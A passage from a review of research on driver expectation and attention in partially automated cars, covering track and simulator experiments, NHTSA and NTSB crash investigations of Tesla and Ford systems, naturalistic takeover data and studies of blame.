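Experiencing the surprise event had a clearer effect than the promise. Across all the Virginia Tech groups, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points after the event (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.7), mainly because of the video trials. The odds that drivers had their hands off the wheel most of the time roughly halved.

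| Task | Change in eyes-off-road time after the event | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No secondary task | +0.8 points | −1.8 to +3.4 |
| First text message | −3.2 points | −5.9 to −0.6 |
| Second text message | −2.1 points | −4.8 to +0.5 |
| Video | −8.0 points | −10.6 to −5.4 |

Texting probably changed less because the researchers recorded drivers from reaching for the phone until finishing the reply, so drivers had to look at the phone for much of that time. A driver can stop watching a video at any moment, which makes the video trials a better test of willingness to look away. The event removed only part of the distraction even in the video trials. Averaged over the track trials, drivers looked away 35 points more with a video than with no task.

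The event changed drivers' behaviour even though the researchers had told them that no further surprises were planned. Trust in the steering did not fall significantly, and over the whole study it rose by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. Drivers still behaved as if they felt that something might happen.

There are good reasons for the three to differ. The researchers had concealed the first event, so drivers might reasonably have doubted that it was the last. They had also ruled out only planned events, so the car could still have failed by itself. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much one event could matter to someone who ignored what the researchers said and judged only by the track trials. After six quiet trials, the rule gives a 1 in 8 chance of an event in the next one. An event in the seventh raises that to 2 in 9, and five more quiet trials would lower it to 1 in 7.

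Drivers' behaviour could change while their trust stayed steady because trust concerns the share of hazards the car can handle, whereas the event may have raised the number of hazards they expected. The published trust ratings also covered only steering, and half of the drivers had met a slow vehicle, which gave them no evidence about how well the car steered. The other half may have learned afterwards that a person in the back seat had steered the car out of its lane. If so, they had little reason to blame the automation. Trust ratings alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

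It is less certain that the change came from a higher felt probability. A fright can make people more alert without changing what they think will happen next, and the event may have reminded drivers how bad a crash would be. Every driver experienced an event in the same trial, and some may have looked at the video less by the eighth or twelfth trial anyway, perhaps because they were bored with it. A comparison group that drove all 12 trials without an event would have shown whether this happened.

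The experiment also shows little about how long the effect lasts. Drivers did only five more trials, over roughly a quarter of an hour, and the researchers did not report whether attention drifted back during them. Young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a serious collision, but those collisions were real.

### Expected warnings and predictable failures

Drivers can also learn that they will have to take over at a particular place. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, tested this with professional truck drivers on an oval test track in Germany. The truck drove itself on the straights at about 90 km/h, as in Level 3 automation, while drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet.

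Drivers knew to expect a yellow warning at the end of each straight, which gave them a ten-second countdown before they had to steer through a steep curve. A red warning to take over at once could appear anywhere on the straights, sometimes with a sudden twitch of the steering. The analysis covers 20 drivers.

Expecting a warning changed where drivers looked. In the main part of the experiment, their eyes were already on the road for 33 of the 67 yellow warnings, but for only one red warning. Expectation also strongly affected how soon they had their hands on the wheel. Among drivers whose hands were off the wheel, however, the average times were close, at 0.71 seconds for yellow warnings and 0.77 seconds for red ones without a twitch. Much of the overall effect may therefore come from drivers who had taken hold of the wheel before the expected warning appeared.

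Expectation had no significant effect on the time until drivers first steered or used a pedal, which averaged 1.22 seconds for yellow warnings and 1.11 for red ones. This is only weak evidence that expectation does not speed up responses, because the expected warning was also less urgent, and drivers with ten seconds to spare had no reason to hurry. On the last straight, a red warning replaced the yellow one at the usual place, and response times did not change significantly. Since drivers expected some warning there in both cases, the comparison tests how they respond to an unexpected type of warning, but not how they respond when they don't expect to have to act.

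Lotz and colleagues put no obstacles on the track, so the experiment could not show an effect on crashes. The readiness they measured was also tied to location, since drivers prepared as each curve approached and could relax on the next straight. The whole drive took only about 45 minutes.

Cues in the road scene can have a similar effect on readiness. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared simulated failures that drivers could predict from cues outside the car with failures that had no such cues. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness when the failure was predictable. Because the cues gave drivers more information and also changed what they expected, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The result also applies only to the moments before a failure, and a cue does not help a driver who is not looking when it appears.

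### Asking drivers to watch before they have to act

A car could make drivers expect a greater need to act in the places where it is most likely to need their help. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, reports a simulator experiment that used "monitoring requests" to do this. The car drove itself through towns and countryside while people played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, they received a request to monitor the road. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, when the car was five seconds from hitting them. In another drive, the same people got only the takeover request.

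The monitoring requests made drivers more likely to watch the road and quicker to respond. When the takeover request came, drivers were looking at the road in 61 of 68 cases with a monitoring request, compared with 15 of 67 without one. With a monitoring request, they also had their hands on the wheel 3.02 seconds sooner, braked 0.44 seconds sooner (about 6 metres of travel at 50 km/h), and kept a longer minimum time to collision. They braked unnecessarily at only one of 114 empty crossings.

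Only one crash occurred in these two drives, too few for a comparison. It happened without a monitoring request, and the driver had deliberately held off braking to see whether the car would brake itself. As with the Virginia Tech drivers who left the braking to cruise control, a driver who is curious about what the car will do can appear to trust it too much.

The effect on looking did not carry over to the rest of the drive. Between crossings, drivers looked at the road 17.7% of the time in the drive with monitoring requests and 16.4% in the drive without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The drivers in this experiment were allowed to look away, but a Level 2 driver, who must keep watching the road, might get used to such requests and take their absence as permission to stop watching.

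Lu tested a related danger in a final drive. Drivers received a request to monitor the road, but no takeover request followed when two pedestrians stepped out. Drivers responded later than when a takeover request had followed, and some failed to respond. They may have been waiting for the takeover request. But a takeover request also speeds up responses by attracting attention, so the delay does not prove that drivers were relying on it. Comparing these drivers with a group that had never received takeover requests would show how much of the delay came from learning to expect them.

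Monitoring requests might also lose their effect with use. Pedestrians appeared at two of every five crossings in the main drives, but on real roads drivers would find no hazard after nearly all such requests. Lu cites a 2017 study by Tijerina and colleagues in which drivers showed a "cry wolf" effect after frequent notifications that needed no response. Each of Lu's main drives lasted about 14 minutes, which is too short to tell whether drivers would keep looking up after months of empty crossings.

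### Displays that raise or lower the expected need to act

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez), a Toronto experiment, shows that the same kind of aid can make drivers less ready in one respect and safer in another. In a simulated Level 2 car, 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers each used one of three displays. The basic display showed only whether the automation was on. The second added takeover requests and showed how hard a vehicle ahead could brake before the car would need help. The third added a simplified picture of the surrounding traffic.

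Every driver had a touchscreen task and faced eight developing conflicts, four of which the car could not handle alone. The table compares the displays, with 16 drivers for each.

| Display | Odds of acting or preparing early, relative to basic | Trust, relative to basic (seven-point scale) | Closest gap when the driver had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 0 | Shortest |
| Capability and takeover requests | 0.26 | +1.6 | Longer |
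| Capability, takeover requests and traffic | 2.6 | +0.9 | Longest |

With the capability display, no driver acted before an event began. These drivers took longer than the others to look at the cues and, unlike the others, did not cut down on the touchscreen task once the cues appeared. Some prepared to intervene but acted only after the takeover request. This makes sense if they had learned from the display to expect an alert whenever they needed to take over.

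In conflicts that the car could not handle, drivers with the capability display still had longer gaps than drivers with the basic display, because the requests were always correct. The longer gaps therefore depended on warnings that drivers would not get in a silent failure. In conflicts that the car could handle, drivers with the capability display had shorter gaps than either of the other groups.

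Drivers trusted the car more with both of the fuller displays, but their anticipation rose only with the traffic display and fell with the other. Higher trust therefore does not always mean that drivers are less prepared. The traffic display may have made drivers more confident in the car while also showing them when they would soon need to intervene.

The experiment cannot show whether the displays changed the number of crashes. He and colleagues recorded only 17 collisions in 384 conflicts and did not analyse them separately. Each driver used a display for four drives of about six minutes each, so it is also unclear whether the traffic display would hold drivers' attention after the novelty wore off.

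### Displays for silent failures

In a silent failure, a display might reveal that the car has missed something. Wang and colleagues tested windscreen displays that put boxes around detected objects, drew the planned path, or did both. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it or the planned path ran straight through the hazard. A fourth group had no such display. After a practice failure, each driver met six silent failures in one drive.

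The displays changed drivers' reported awareness and trust but had no significant direct effect on whether or how early they took over. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures analysed. Wang and colleagues found an indirect path in which all three displays were associated with higher situation awareness, which was in turn associated with successful takeovers. They conclude that the displays help by improving awareness.

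The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers assigned the displays at random, so the displays probably raised reported awareness. But drivers rated their awareness after each failure, when they already knew the outcome. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian might well report a better understanding of the situation than someone who had not. The second link in the path could therefore run the other way, with the outcome affecting the rating.

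The lack of a direct effect is also only weak evidence that the displays do not work. With 12 drivers per display, Wang and colleagues calculated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They did detect larger effects. Drivers took control 0.59 seconds later at night, and 1.06 seconds earlier when hazards were in plain view than when they were hidden. The researchers did not test whether any benefit would last beyond the single drive.

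### How much the null results mean

Many of these manipulations were probably too weak to test the theory. The two promises in the Virginia Tech study differed by a few sentences, and drivers then had 45 minutes on public roads to form their own opinion of the car. The researchers also report no direct evidence that the promise changed how likely drivers thought a failure was. Without such evidence, a null result could mean either that expectation does not affect response times or that the promise did not change what drivers expected.

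Experiments also tend to make every participant expect trouble. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, drivers had been warned of collisions and met a failure in every automated trial, so a different steering style could do little to change how likely they thought a failure was. Wang's drivers had a failure about every five minutes. Expecting a failure every ten minutes instead of every five may have no effect, but expecting one every 10,000 hours instead of every 100 could matter a great deal. None of these experiments tested a difference like the one between 100 and 10,000 hours.

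Effects were strongest when the signal was specific and drivers had learned that it was accurate, as with the curve at the end of each straight or the request before a crossing. Drivers then knew when and where to expect to act. General statements about the car's ability had weaker effects, perhaps because they gave drivers no reason to look up at any particular moment. However, a Level 2 car can give a specific signal only about trouble it can foresee.

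Effects on crashes are even harder to detect. In the Volvo experiments, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a manipulation that halved that rate, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group, each meeting the obstacle once. One such group would be larger than the entire Virginia Tech experiment. Repeating the obstacle would give more data from fewer people, but the first one would change what drivers expected.

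## What real crashes show

Most experiments on drivers' expectations have been too small to measure effects on crashes, so evidence from real roads matters too. US investigators have examined hundreds of crashes that involved partial automation. In many, the hazard was visible for several seconds but the driver barely responded. These drivers may have been waiting for the car to act, but they may also have been asleep, drunk or looking at a phone.

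### NHTSA's review of Autopilot crashes

In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes, each with an initial allegation that Autopilot was on during the crash or leading up to it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
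| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The frontal crashes, which killed 14 people, are the most relevant to expectation. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to estimate how long before impact an engaged driver could have seen the hazard.

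| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver therefore had at least five seconds. Drivers on Volvo's test track had only about three seconds after the lead vehicle swerved.

NHTSA was also able to determine how the driver responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. Together, these figures mean that in at least 60% of the crashes, the driver neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all.

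Drivers who respond in time rarely appear in crash files, so these percentages do not measure how often supervising drivers fail to respond. Suppose 1,000 drivers meet a hazard their car has missed. If 940 avoid it, 50 respond too late and crash, and 10 respond early but crash anyway, then 83% of the crashes involve a late response, but only 5% of the drivers responded late. The analysis also does not compare these crashes with crashes during manual driving, in which late braking may be common too.

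The 111 accidental overrides involve a different mistaken expectation. NHTSA studied 55 of them in detail. The driver had apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automated steering without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 cases, the crash followed within five seconds. These drivers may have judged the car's abilities correctly but been wrong about whether it was steering. Some of the Tesla drivers filmed by Banks and colleagues made the same mistake.

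### Expected and true capability

In its *ODI Resume* (2024), NHTSA concluded that there was "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA found that Autopilot was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving, which made drivers confident, but did too little to keep them engaged. This combination was unusual among Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched off its steering if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves.

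The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", which it thought suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to overestimate the system. Other carmakers use more cautious words such as "assist" and "team". The survey of Super Cruise and Autopilot users suggests that the name is not the whole problem.

NHTSA has good evidence that many of the crashes were avoidable, but weaker evidence that mistaken expectations caused them. It relied on crash data, vehicle tests, published research and the judgement of human-factors specialists. Neither of its two closing documents reports what the drivers in the crashes expected the car to do.

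In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every version of Autopilot, for a remedy intended to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether the system was on. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another to check whether the remedy worked. Better warnings could help drivers who look away, but the Volvo experiments suggest they do less for a driver who is watching the road and expects the car to brake. NHTSA also found that drivers had crashed while meeting the engagement requirements Tesla used before the recall.

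Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has upgraded an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. That investigation began after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. In 2025, the agency opened a separate investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology.

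NHTSA also had three investigations of Ford's BlueCruise pending in spring 2026, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. In September, it began to investigate openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many existing cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles. Crashes into stopped vehicles recur in these investigations, but an open investigation does not establish that the software or a driver's trust in it caused a crash.

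### The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot issue regulations, has published more detail on individual drivers. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles on a motorway at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, and three people died.

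| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and limit | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72 mph in a 45 mph zone |
| Line of sight to the stationary vehicle | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, less if traffic blocked the view |
| Gaze in the last 5 seconds | Mostly on the navigation screen | Forward, but probably on a phone |
| Hands | Off the wheel | Forearms on the wheel, an object like a phone in the left hand |
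| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's blood alcohol | Police saw no signs of intoxication | About twice the legal standard |

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look watched the road for 0.4 seconds or less. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset Ford's five-second timer, so the car classed the driver as attentive. Counting the time before the two alerts, the NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

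The NTSB discusses both estimates that make up the expected need to act. Traffic was light at 9:48 p.m., so any driver would have had little reason to expect a stopped vehicle. But the NTSB also attributes the driver's distraction to overreliance on the automation. It notes that the driver had bought the car new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked, yet kept looking away after two alerts.

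The driver's statements provide little support for either view. The driver told police about seeing "a black thing, and that's about all". When speaking with Ford's staff, the driver reported having paid attention but possibly having glanced at the navigation screen. Through a lawyer, the driver declined an NTSB interview. The driver does not mention expecting the car to stop in either published account. Automated steering makes it easier to look away for five seconds because the car stays in its lane, but a driver can do so without thinking about the brakes.

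A driver who did think about whether the car would brake could easily have been wrong. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because false detections might make the car brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual said that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention this limit. It also said that automatic emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at any speed, but warned that it could perform worse in some conditions, such as at night.

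The limit applied only to vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving, so a driver would not have learned of it from the manual or from a long record of smooth braking in traffic.

The Philadelphia crash is harder to interpret. The car recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact, which would normally count as perfect attention. But a photograph the car took two seconds before impact shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When the NTSB put someone in the same position in a similar car, the monitoring system classed looking at a phone as looking at the road.

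NTSB could not examine the phone, so it does not know what was on the screen. The driver had also been drinking, had used cannabis at some point and was travelling 27 mph over the limit. Any of these could have contributed to the crash, so investigators cannot isolate the effect of the driver's confidence in the car. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

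### What investigators mean by overreliance

The NTSB had already investigated Tesla crashes in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, and in Culver City and Mountain View, California. The 2016 Williston crash was the first fatal crash involving partial automation that it investigated. In all four cases, the NTSB found that the probable cause included driver inattention or distraction from overreliance on automation.

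The evidence of inattention is clearest in the Mountain View crash, where the driver was playing a game on a phone. In the other three crashes, the NTSB inferred disengagement from the driver's failure to respond to an obvious hazard. Using that disengagement to explain the failure to respond risks the same circularity as the predictive processing account of late responses.

The NTSB's definition of overreliance covers anyone who uses automation without monitoring it properly, or in conditions it was not designed for, whatever they expect the car to do. A driver who thinks the car might well miss a stopped vehicle but reads a message anyway is therefore overreliant. Correcting that driver's beliefs about the car would not help, because they are already accurate.

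### Sleep and override

Some crashes that look like failures of supervision have little to do with how likely the driver thought a hazard was. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to Condon, the NTSB's preliminary findings show that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McClenagan (2026) writes in *Preliminary NTSB findings* that this supports what local investigators had found.

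The recorded data do not show why the driver pressed the pedal. The case has gone to court, and Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* describes the arrest. But the pedal data rule out the possibility that the driver was passively waiting for the car to brake. They also show why researchers should be careful with early reports that automation was "on", which are often based on what a driver said at the scene.

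A sleeping driver cannot be waiting for the car to brake either. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes an October 2026 crash in Fairfield, California, in which the driver told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. The police were still investigating, so his account may be incomplete.

Expectation could still have an indirect effect in such cases. Someone who trusts the car may set off when tired, or pick up a phone they would leave alone when driving manually. By the time the hazard appears, though, the immediate problem is sleep or distraction.

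To distinguish such drivers from those waiting for the car to act, investigators would need at least a record of gaze, pedal and steering inputs, and warnings. US rules do not require carmakers to record how partial automation was operating before a crash. One of the Ford modules in the San Antonio crash failed to record it, and the same type of module in the Philadelphia crash kept only the last two seconds before impact. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, it could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

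### Takeovers in everyday driving

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides some of the evidence on successful interventions that crash files lack. The dataset contains 16,446 recordings of takeovers from automation in ordinary driving, covering 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each recording lasts 20 seconds and is centered on the moment the automation switched off. About a third come from cars controlled by openpilot, and the rest from cars using the manufacturer's system.

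Most drivers who take over do so for reasons other than a hazard, such as turning, changing lanes or approaching a red light that the car cannot handle. Wang and Zhou excluded these cases, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the same lane or behind the same vehicle.

When drivers braked or steered during these takeovers, they began before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases. Supervising drivers therefore often act on their own initiative, but they may not have anticipated trouble, because pressing the brake is a common way to switch the automation off. The 65.6% figure also supports Louw and colleagues' point that the moment of switching off is a poor measure of when a driver starts to respond.

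Danger often increased after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

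Some of this decline is unavoidable. At a constant closing speed, time to collision falls by one second every second. For a gap of *d* metres closing at *v* metres per second, it begins to rise only when

rate at which the closing speed falls > *v*²/*d*

A driver closing a 30-metre gap at 5 m/s has six seconds and needs to reduce the closing speed by more than 0.83 m/s every second. Moderate braking is enough, but it takes time to build up. The 78.5% figure therefore means that a driver who waits for the car loses some more time after deciding to act, not that the drivers reacted badly.

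Wang and Zhou also tested whether looming could explain why drivers took over. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving in situations where the automation was still in control. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming was stronger than the model predicted for a human driver. This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car lets a gap close faster than they would. But the result cannot show whether drivers had expected the car to brake or just preferred a larger gap.

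The recordings have the opposite selection problem from crash files, because every one contains a takeover. They leave out drivers who looked at a phone throughout a hazard and avoided a crash only by luck. They also show the road but not the driver's eyes. Some participants chose to install openpilot and share their data, so they may know more about automation than most owners.

Crash files and takeover recordings together show that drivers intervene in time in some cases but not in others. To find out how often they intervene in time, researchers would need to count every hazard that the automation missed in one group of cars, including those that ended harmlessly even though the driver did nothing.

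### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

A 2024 study by Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cited by NTSB, compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features. The cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates after the study adjusted for differences such as headlight quality. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature rather than a safety feature.

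Crash avoidance features have a better record. Research that NTSB cites has found that forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking reduce crashes. A Level 2 car usually has these features too, so comparing it with an older car that has neither would credit the automation with their benefits.

Drivers' expectations could still cause harm despite the IIHS result. The automation might prevent some crashes, for example by keeping cars in their lanes, while inattentive supervision causes others. The study also compared cars with and without the system, rather than miles driven with it on and off, so an effect could be too diluted to detect. If drivers used the automation for 20% of their miles and it raised their risk by 20% on those miles, their overall crash rate would rise by only 4%. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

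Counts of crashes with the automation on would avoid the dilution, but they are unreliable. US regulators have required carmakers to report certain Level 2 crashes since 2021. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. NTSB thinks much of this difference comes from how the companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send back data automatically, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB.

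Even Tesla does not learn of every crash involving its cars. According to NHTSA, the company receives data mainly when an airbag or a similar device has deployed and the car still has a working antenna and mobile signal. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. Comparing airbag crashes in one group of cars with all police-reported crashes in another would therefore make the first group look more than five times safer, even if both had the same risk.

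Mileage matters just as much. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and drivers tend to use automation where it works well. A fair comparison would need miles driven with the automation on and off, on similar roads and in similar weather. It would also have to include crashes that happen just after a driver takes over in the automation count. Otherwise, a crash could be counted as manual because the driver braked half a second before impact.

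### What an attentive driver could have done

NHTSA and NTSB often conclude that an attentive driver could have avoided a crash or made it less severe. This is usually a reasonable judgement, but investigators make it knowing that the vehicle ahead was stationary. The driver had to work that out, and a vehicle can be in view for a long time before it is obviously stationary.

The NTSB says looming would have been the main cue in San Antonio. For a car 1.8 metres wide approached at 75 mph, the image grows at about 0.02 degrees per second at 12 seconds from impact, 0.12 at five seconds and 0.34 at three. A driver braking at 8 m/s² would have to start at least 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. So for several of the 12 seconds that the vehicle was visible, the driver would have had little information about its speed, apart from any flashing hazard lights.

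The best evidence that the San Antonio crash was avoidable comes from a driver ahead of the Ford who was controlling her speed manually. She saw the stopped vehicle and changed lanes faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. The evidence is weaker for the Philadelphia crash, where a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers, although the police report did not mention distraction or impairment. NTSB says only that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the hazard and "at least initiate" an avoidance manoeuvre.

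Investigators' conclusions also depend on the kind of attentive driver they use for comparison. On Volvo's test track, 28% of supervising drivers hit the obstacle, and nearly all of them were looking at the road just before impact. Without gaze data, investigators could not tell many of these drivers from one who was reading a phone. It is reasonable to judge whether a crash was physically avoidable by considering a manual driver who knows that nobody else will brake, but this is a poor way to predict what people will do when they supervise a car.

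Crash files may also overrepresent hazards that drivers had no reason to expect. Morando found that drivers look up more in traffic, so they are probably better prepared for a queue at rush hour than for a stationary car on a quiet motorway. If so, few of the hazards that drivers anticipated well will lead to crashes for investigators to study.

### Blame for crashes that drivers could not avoid

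The public tends to blame the driver even when it recognises that the driver had little chance of avoiding the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people to read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then encountered an unfamiliar situation and prompted the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed.

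Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was fully attentive, briefly choosing a podcast, briefly thinking about dinner, reading the news for a few minutes, or absorbed in a daydream about holidays. Participants then used 100-point scales to rate the driver's awareness and ability to intervene, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were.

Participants rated distracted drivers as about 31 points less aware than attentive drivers, and associated lower awareness with less ability to take control. Yet they did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points below. They blamed distracted drivers about 10 points more than attentive ones (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 21.5).

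A driver who chose to read the news can reasonably be blamed for a crash they could no longer avoid, because their choice created the problem. That argument is weaker for a driver whose mind wandered during a long, uneventful drive, but participants did not blame these drivers significantly less. Beckers and colleagues argue that this is unfair, because supervising automation makes people's minds more likely to wander.

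The study measured opinions about short written stories, not the decisions of courts or investigators. The car in the stories also warned the driver, which would not happen in a silent failure. Participants might have blamed the manufacturer more if the car had continued towards the hazard without warning.

The prospect of blame also affects the evidence about drivers' expectations. After a fatal crash, drivers have reasons to say the car was in control, to insist they were watching the road, or to say nothing on a lawyer's advice. Investigators can check the first two claims if the car recorded enough data. But no sensor records what the driver expected the car to do, and knowing the outcome may influence the driver's later account.
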